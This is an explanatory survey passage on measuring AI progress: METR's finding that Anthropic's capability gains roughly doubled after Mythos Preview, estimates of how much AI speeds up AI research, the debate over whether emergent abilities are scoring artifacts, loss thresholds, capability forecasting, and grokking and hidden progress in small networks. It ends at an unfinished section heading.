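Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its score on the capability index was well above the company's earlier trend. Estimates of how far ahead it was depend partly on the rate used to convert points into time. A model six points above the trend line is about five months ahead at 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the best reasoning models, but a year ahead at 6 points a year, the rate for other models.

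*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months. By that estimate, the model was only a little over six months ahead of schedule, because the old trend would have produced two months of progress anyway. Reporting the whole gain therefore gives a larger figure than reporting only the distance above the trend, even with the same scores.

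The essay also raises the possibility that the scores were too high. Anthropic calculated them partly from its own benchmarks, and it may have optimised its models more for those than for the benchmarks Epoch AI runs. If so, Mythos Preview would look further above the public trend than it was.

Claude Opus 4.7, which appeared at about the same time as Mythos Preview, was much weaker. If a general improvement in Anthropic's methods had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. According to leaked information cited in the essay, it belonged to a new tier above the Opus models. Adding a larger tier abruptly raises a company's best score, while its smaller models can continue along the old trend.

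The essay therefore suggests that the jump could be temporary, with progress slowing again once training computation returned to its trend. It reports finding no reliable figures for how much computation Anthropic used. METR later saw the company's internal figures and said it was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

The two accounts can both be right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Mythos Preview may have used about as much computation as the long-run trend predicts, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less. Mythos Preview would then look like a leap mostly because it is being compared with unusually small models. Only Anthropic has the figures to check this.

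### What unreleased models add

METR could look beyond public models because Anthropic gave it access to internal data from August to October 2026. Its staff reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not use the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date a model by the day most employees got access to it. That put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

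The main result comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty in this estimate because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no break, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

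In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public scores alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A rough calculation shows why a few later models can matter so much. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI rose by about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 points a year before it. Suppose Mythos produced a six-point step in April 2026. The table gives the total gain since October 2025 under three explanations. In the last one, the slope after the step is 1.63 times the old slope, a figure dprkay obtained by refitting the graph.

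| Date | Lasting slope change only | Step only | Step and milder slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, just after the step | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| October 2026 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 25.7 |

The explanations' predictions for April differ by less than a point. If models were evenly spaced through the year, a straight line fitted to the whole year of the step-only case would rise by about 24 points a year. That is 1.6 times the old rate, even though the underlying rate never changed. An estimate of 1.7 from public models is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

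By October, the index is 7.5 points higher under a lasting change of slope than under a step alone, so models from the second half of the year can be used to distinguish the two. They are much less useful for ruling out a step combined with a milder slope change, because the two explanations differ by only 2.8 points in October. dprkay notes that pairs of Anthropic models with the same date, one public and one internal, already differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

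dprkay favours this combined explanation. Researchers need time to make good use of a better model, and training its successor takes months, so Mythos could not have sped up Anthropic's research the moment it became available. Allowing ten weeks for this gives a slope 1.69 times the old one. On dprkay's view, METR may be right that Anthropic is now progressing at twice the old pace, but for much of 2026 the figure was closer to 1.5.

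This analysis is limited because dprkay used a version of METR's graph redrawn by an AI model, and because trying several sets of models and trend lines makes it easier to find one that fits by chance. With so few models and such wide margins of error, METR's single faster slope and dprkay's combination are both reasonable.

### A late break at Anthropic or a second one for the field

Anthropic's acceleration need not mean that the field as a whole sped up again. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) points out that the 2024 break in the capability index came from OpenAI's models, which began improving about twice as fast and took the lead. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company had one break, and the best score at any given date did not begin rising four times as fast.

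nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's break is the same one OpenAI had earlier, caused by large-scale training of reasoning models and delayed by about a year. On this account, AI assistance with research is not needed to explain the change. OpenAI's break came when AI agents were too weak to be much help, and nobody attributed it to them.

METR's own comparison gives this idea some support. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A company that starts behind and catches up will also show a larger acceleration than the field, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October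 2025* (2026) says that Anthropic's slow earlier progress could have inflated the result.

The pooled result of 1.4 cannot settle whether late adoption alone explains the acceleration. If it does, the other developers should have shown no new acceleration, but pooling them with Anthropic would still give a figure between 1 and 1.9. Future scores could settle the question, because a delayed reasoning break should leave Anthropic on a straight, steeper line, whereas help from ever better AI researchers should make that line keep bending upwards.

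### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's faster progress, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. This is close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

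If AI is behind most of the doubling, its effect on individual researchers has to be much greater than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{progress}}=g_{\text{computation}}+g_{\text{methods}} .$$

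Faster research affects only the second term. If the two terms were previously equal, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If methods previously contributed two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Researchers also need computation to run experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

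$$\text{rate of improvement in methods}\propto \text{labour}^{1/2}\times\text{experiments}^{1/2} .$$

With no additional computation for experiments, a two- to threefold increase in the rate needs four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour. By this she means each researcher doing ten days of work per calendar day, not ten times as many researchers.

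This figure depends heavily on the assumed exponent. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the increase in labour is only 3.7-fold with a labour exponent of 0.7, but 21-fold with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra notes that ten is close to an estimate by Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR gave the result little weight. The agreement is encouraging, but neither figure is a measurement.

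Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective measure, lines of code per engineer per day, which had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

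In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they ran far more. But another thought hiring was the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no agreed estimate of how much of it was due to AI.

Even a real slope change caused by AI need not lead to further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better models now do much more research work. The findings are also evidence against the view that a shortage of computation would keep extra labour from having much effect, because progress doubled without faster growth in computation. A shortage could still slow the loop later.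 Davidson adds that some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

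### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR's figure of 80% is supported. One Anthropic employee thought a factor other than AI best explained the acceleration, but dprkay's quotation from the assessment shows that Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

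METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled rests partly on this hidden evidence, so problems with the AECI calculation do not necessarily undermine it. But METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain even with access to it. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling, and thought the true multiple could easily be 1.3 or 3.

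Differences between public and private statements can also change how sudden a result looks. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To readers of the public report, the acceleration seemed to arrive in November, although it had been building inside the company for months.

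### Gradual gains in ordinary work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, used workers' ratings and found broad, gradual gains. These gains were smooth mainly across tasks of different lengths, whereas Epoch AI and METR were looking for a change over time. Both sets of findings can hold, because a developer can double its rate of progress from one month to the next and still improve a little on every kind of task.

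Success rates also improved much more slowly than on METR's tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% to 70% in the 15 months to the third quarter of 2025, so the odds of success grew about 1.6-fold, from 1.5 to 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, METR's horizons would grow about 13-fold over the same period. If β equals 1 on METR's curve, the odds of success on any given task would grow by the same factor.

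This difference is compatible with a break mainly in programming and mathematics, the possibility Epoch AI raised in its caveats. Automatic tests and human ratings also measure different things. Two workers may disagree about whether the same answer is good enough, which flattens the results, so the ratings might understate how much the models improved.

A rise from 60% to 70% does not show whether the rate changed during the period. To detect a break, the study would need enough ratings of models from before and after reasoning models appeared to estimate the two rates separately. The period also ended before October 2025, so the study provides no evidence about Mythos or Anthropic's later acceleration. If a repeat with models from 2026 found that the success rate still rose by about eight points a year while capability indices rose twice as fast as before, the acceleration would be largely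 confined to the kinds of task those indices measure.

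## Abilities that appear with scale, and the case that scoring creates them

Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and method, so trends over time don't isolate the effect of any one of these. Comparing models that differ mainly in size avoids this problem. Some of the sharpest recorded jumps in performance come from such comparisons. These jumps started a long argument about whether the models' abilities had improved suddenly or only their scores had.

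*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. By this definition, nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend of the small models.

Arithmetic is one of their main examples. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model in eight sizes, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how often each size added two numbers correctly after seeing 50 worked examples:

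| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Three-digit sums | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.55% | 0.75% | 0.90% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

Making the model 54 times larger, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, raised the score on three-digit sums by less than one point. The last two increases in size raised it by almost 80 points. The largest model is 13 times the size of the second largest, so the results don't show whether the score jumped at some size between them or rose steadily.

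The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a developer trains the model. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. They also found techniques that work only above a certain size. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps, as developers later trained reasoning models to do, helped only once the model had roughly 100 billion parameters.

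Mathematics was less prone to such jumps than the addition example suggests. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, by how performance changed with model scale. To their surprise, a relatively low share of the tasks labelled as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent.

### How scoring can bend a smooth curve

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers' choice of score had created many of these jumps. They started from the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, so its chance of producing the correct next token (a fragment of text) rises smoothly too. But when a test requires an exact match, the model gets credit only if every token in the answer is correct, so its chance of getting credit is the chances for each token multiplied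 together.

For a model with *N* parameters and an answer of *L* tokens, Schaeffer and colleagues write

$$p_N=e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx p_N^{\,L}=e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}} .$$

Here *p* is the chance that a single token is correct, and *c* and α are constants, with α below zero so that the loss falls as *N* grows. The same multiplication applies to the steps of a calculation or a proof, if one wrong step ruins the result:

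| Accuracy per step | All 5 steps correct | All 20 steps correct | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |

If a 20-step answer scores only when every step is right, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46. On a 100-step answer, the model seems unable to do the task at all until it gets well over 95% of the steps right.

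Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

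"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that, with many more test problems, even the small models scored above chance under exact matching. A small test can hide this, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time.

Researchers used image recognition to show that scoring can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Small networks' accuracy on single handwritten digits rose smoothly with network size. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability abruptly.

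### How much the count of measures shows

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that at most five of the 39 scoring measures used on BIG-Bench produced apparent emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grading gives credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

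The 92% figure would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two measures. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause.

The count of five has a different weakness. It relies on a formula that divides the range of a family's scores by the typical change from one model to the next:

$$\text{emergence score}=\frac{\pm(\max y-\min y)}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}} .$$

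The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. For GPT-3's three-digit sums, the formula gives 321 with all eight models and 10.6 with only the four largest, although the jump at the end is the same in both cases. The result therefore depends heavily on how many small, failing models a developer tested.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation from long answers, because the model picks only one option and there is nothing to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that credit on a question flips from zero to one when the correct option becomes more probable than the others. But an average over hundreds of questions will jump only if many of them flip at about the same model size. The same condition made steady improvement look sudden on a test with equally hard items.

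### A check on GPT-3's addition

The formula for exact matching makes a prediction that anyone can test on GPT-3's results. Taking logarithms gives −ln(accuracy) = *L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>. Each doubling of the model's size should therefore shrink −ln(accuracy) by the same percentage, however many tokens the answer has. For three-digit sums, it did not:

| Range of model sizes | −ln(accuracy) at each end | Fall per doubling of size |
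|---|---|---|
| 125M to 6.7B | 6.5 to 4.7 | 5% |
| 6.7B to 13B | 4.7 to 2.5 | 49% |
| 13B to 175B | 2.5 to 0.2 | 48% |

Exact matching makes the curve look more dramatic, but it does not explain why the underlying quantity began to fall about ten times as fast. Schaeffer and colleagues say their argument requires only a smooth improvement, not this particular formula. But a smooth curve that steepens this much would still need an explanation other than the scoring. They mention one possible explanation, a scaling law whose exponent changes at some size. They also accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

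This check is rough because it treats the average accuracy over all problems as if every problem were equally hard. Random guessing at a three-digit answer would give a value of about 6.9, so the smallest models' results were close to the worst possible and could show little of a trend.

Wei and colleagues had found something similar by measuring loss. They already knew that exact matching could hide gradual gains, so they examined six emergent tasks on which small LaMDA models scored near chance. The loss on the correct answers was improving even among those small models, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent visibly at the model size where the score began to rise sharply. On another set of three tasks, scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit.

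### Steps that depend on one another

The multiplication assumes errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge "is not true". Suppose a model averages 90% accuracy per step, but gets 99% of steps right on half the problems and 81% on the other half. It would get about 42% of 20-step answers fully right, compared with 12% if errors were independent. When errors cluster on hard problems, a model starts to succeed at long tasks at a lower average step accuracy, and its score rises more gradually as that accuracy improves.

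The assumption also fails when models can find and fix their own mistakes. If a model gets 10% of steps wrong but repairs 80% of those errors before answering, only 2% of its steps remain wrong, and it gets 67% of 20-step answers right. Two skills that improve together can produce a steeper rise than either would alone. If accuracy before repair rose from 90% to 95% while the share of errors repaired rose from zero to 80%, the score on 20-step answers would rise from 12% to 82%. Without repairs, it would reach only 36%.

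A task may also need several distinct skills. Adding long numbers, for example, requires adding the digits in each column and carrying. A model that has learned only the first will get most sums with carries wrong, so learning to carry could make its score jump. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, in which networks learn many discrete subtasks and larger networks are more likely to have learned all the ones a task needs. They call it very interesting but say it needs more study. If the hypothesis is right, a score can jump because the model has learned something new.

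### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that some thresholds remain when the measure changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less.

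On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to an average probability of roughly 11% for the correct token. Two of the four, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, contain exam questions. The other two are English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

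Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. They describe normalised performance, with chance set to zero, as

$$\text{performance}(L)=\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, *L* is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and *f* rises as the loss falls. Scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the slope changed there but the score itself did not leap. Du and colleagues still call this "emergent", a word others use for leaps.

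On the two sets of exam questions, one continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct option, stayed flat until the same threshold. Another, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, improved earlier. But until the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. A model that knows nothing can improve its Brier score by being less confident in wrong answers.

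Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. But a smooth improvement in that score need not mean that the model was learning to answer, which weakens the result. Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA models grew, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options moved together and separated only at the size where accuracy rose.

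Du and colleagues' evidence is weaker for mathematics. They scored the word problems only by exact matching, so the threshold there could still come from multiplying the chances of getting each step right. The value 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a target.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found that chance affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained to add numbers using different random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. The models' results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. A larger model may therefore be more likely to land in the better cluster without being better in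 every case. If 10% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average rises gradually, but each run still largely succeeds or fails. Developers cannot afford to train a frontier model many times, so a jump from one frontier model to another could partly be luck.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review this literature and argue that plots of scores cannot settle the question. They would find emergence most convincing if researchers identified a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the ability, and showed that altering the mechanism alters the behaviour. They report such evidence for only a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 that Wei listed have not been tested this way.

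They take this standard from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which points out that emergence in physics need not be abrupt. Fluid dynamics describes water with a few quantities, such as pressure, without following each molecule, and this new, simpler description makes the behaviour emergent. By this definition, how suddenly a score rises does not show how much emergence, if any, is involved.

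By late 2026, few researchers seem to think that scoring explains all reported cases of sudden gains, or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. The exceptions include sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs.

### When only a complete answer counts

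For someone who needs a correct proof, accuracy on whole proofs is what matters, and accuracy per step is an intermediate measure. A proof with 19 valid steps and one false step has 95% accuracy per step but does not establish the theorem. A jump in exact-match accuracy therefore matters to that person, even though the word "mirage" suggests that it is unreal. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the dispute depends on what a measure means for mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences.

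Their argument therefore works much better as an explanation of why scores jump than as a reason to dismiss the jumps. If a model's accuracy on each step of a 20-step problem rises from 90% to 99%, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, which matters to its users. But the jump doesn't mean that there must have been an abrupt internal change in the model.

How sharp the change is for users also depends on what they can do with a flawed answer. If an expert can repair one bad step, an answer with at most one error is good enough:

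| Accuracy per step | No errors in 20 steps | At most one error in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

At 95% accuracy per step, an expert who can find the error would find the model useful, while someone who can't would still get mostly unusable answers. Programs offer more opportunities for repair than proofs do, because a failed test often shows where the fault is and the rest of the program may still work. Real tasks also vary in length. As accuracy per step improves, short tasks become feasible before long ones, so the change takes longer than any single benchmark suggests.

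Multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps can explain why scores on one benchmark rise suddenly, but it cannot explain why METR's time horizons began to grow faster. If a model fails each step with a small probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person needs, the fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four means that error rates also began to halve every four months instead of every seven. METR does not measure steps, and this model of failure is too simple for its tasks, but even if the model were exactly right, it would not explain why error rates began to fall faster.

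### Predicting scores from smaller models

If the scoring argument is right, developers should be able to predict some jumps by tracking a quantity that changes smoothly. OpenAI did this before it finished training GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's pass rate on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over problems and fitted a power law:

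$$-\text{mean}\,\big(\ln \text{pass rate}\big)=\alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where *C* is training computation and α and *k* are fitted constants. This has the same form as the formula for exact matching, with computation in place of model size.

The forecast was accurate for most of the problems it covered. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, because the method needed problems that smaller models could solve at least occasionally. If small models never solve a problem, their pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so there is no curve to extend. The method therefore shows that a rise from a tiny but measurable success rate can be predictable, but it cannot be used to predict when a model will first solve a problem that all its predecessors failed.

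Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that finetuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in less capable models, and that more examples lower the threshold further. By measuring this shift in small models, they could estimate where the ability would appear without finetuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. Their four benchmarks included the GSM8K word problems. The largest GPT-3 model was trained with almost 14 times as much computation as the next largest, so a fourfold range would not have reached it.

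Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 to explain why benchmark scores remained so hard to predict. Their paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, focuses on multiple-choice tests. The probability a model assigns to the correct option is fairly predictable, but the score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the particular wrong options. Suppose that as a model grows, the correct option rises from 10% to 15% while one wrong option rises from 5% to 20%, with the rest of the probability going to text that is not among the options. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it assigns more probability to the correct option than the smaller model did.

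The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, so a continuous measure is not necessarily predictable. This significantly qualifies the 2023 paper's argument. The explanation applies less directly to proofs and programs, where the model does not choose from a fixed list.

Forecasts have since improved, within limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that predictions of task scores are substantially noisier than predictions of loss, though they can be reliable when one developer controls the training conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that some tasks improve steadily as training inputs increase, while others level off or get worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and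 its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-curves. That average can hide a large error on a task where a model suddenly improves. The network was also trained on data from publicly available models, so its accuracy on the largest private ones is unknown.

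## Abrupt learning within a single training run

To see how a single model learns, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Comparing finished models of different sizes does not show this. On some tasks, a model's scores hardly change for a long time during training and then rise quickly.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but starts to succeed on new examples only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 training steps. It showed little sign of learning the other half until 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect on it only after about a million.

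The delay in this example is more remarkable than the speed of the rise. Power and colleagues plotted steps on a logarithmic scale, so the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps looks short, although it is nine tenths of the run.

The length of the delay depends on the training setup. On another table, when the network saw only 25% to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point of the data made learning take 40% to 50% longer, so removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did this by controlling the size of the network's parameters at the start of training.

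### How a small network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. Their network learned addition that wraps around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other sums approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

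The finished network adds by rotation. Turning a dial by 100 positions and then by 20 takes it once round and on to position 7. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines the angles using formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Here *k* sets how far the dial turns for each unit. The network then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 when *c* is right.

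A single dial barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. When *k* is 14, eight units make almost one full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 points and the answer that is off by 8 gets only 1.4. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

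Knowing the algorithm, they could define progress measures, quantities that change more smoothly than the test score and track the mechanism behind it. One is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, which shows how well the rotation method works so far. The other is the loss on training examples when those frequencies are missing, which shows how much the network still relies on memory. These measures divide training into three phases:

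| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It stores the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method gradually takes over on the training sums | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Improves suddenly |

The cleanup phase depends on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The rotation method can work with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it once both methods fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. But Power and colleagues' million-step example used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking.

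The argument that scoring creates jumps does not apply here, because the network's loss on new sums, which is a continuous measure, also fell suddenly. However, the mechanism behind the jump had been developing for thousands of epochs.

These progress measures would have been little use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues could calculate them only after learning which five frequencies the finished network used. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. The first measure began to improve faster when grokking started, so even the hidden progress was not perfectly steady.

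### Hidden progress without memorisation

A long plateau can also occur when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a parity problem, with new examples at every step. Each example was a random string of ones and zeros, and the network had to tell whether the number of ones in certain secret positions was odd or even. If three of 50 positions are secret, there are 19,600 possible combinations of secret positions. A network that has found only two of the three still does no better than chance.

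The networks' error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Barak and colleagues found that training gradually strengthens the network's response to the secret positions. If training were a random search instead, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The distance the network's parameters had moved from their starting values also kept growing while the error was flat. This distance can be calculated without knowing the solution, unlike Nanda and colleagues' measures.

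They also analysed an idealised network that divides the input into *k* blocks, each with one secret position. It calculates a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums together. In this network, the weight *w* on each secret position grows at a rate that depends on the other secret weights:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{\,k-1}.$$

With three blocks and a starting weight of 1, the solution is *w* = 1/(1 − *t*). Suppose each block has 100 positions. The 99 irrelevant ones keep their weight of 1 and add noise with a typical size of about 10, which gives these results:

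| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each secret position | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 66% | 94% | Almost 100% |

In the first three quarters of the time, the secret weights quadruple but accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. Barak and colleagues prove that, as the blocks get larger, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%. The secret weights grow unevenly, taking as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 2 to their final value, but they grow continuously, and someone watching them would see the change coming.

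*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other algorithmic tasks when networks see each example only once. Useful internal features build up while performance is still poor, and then the network suddenly masters the whole task.

### How many abrupt steps can make a smooth curve

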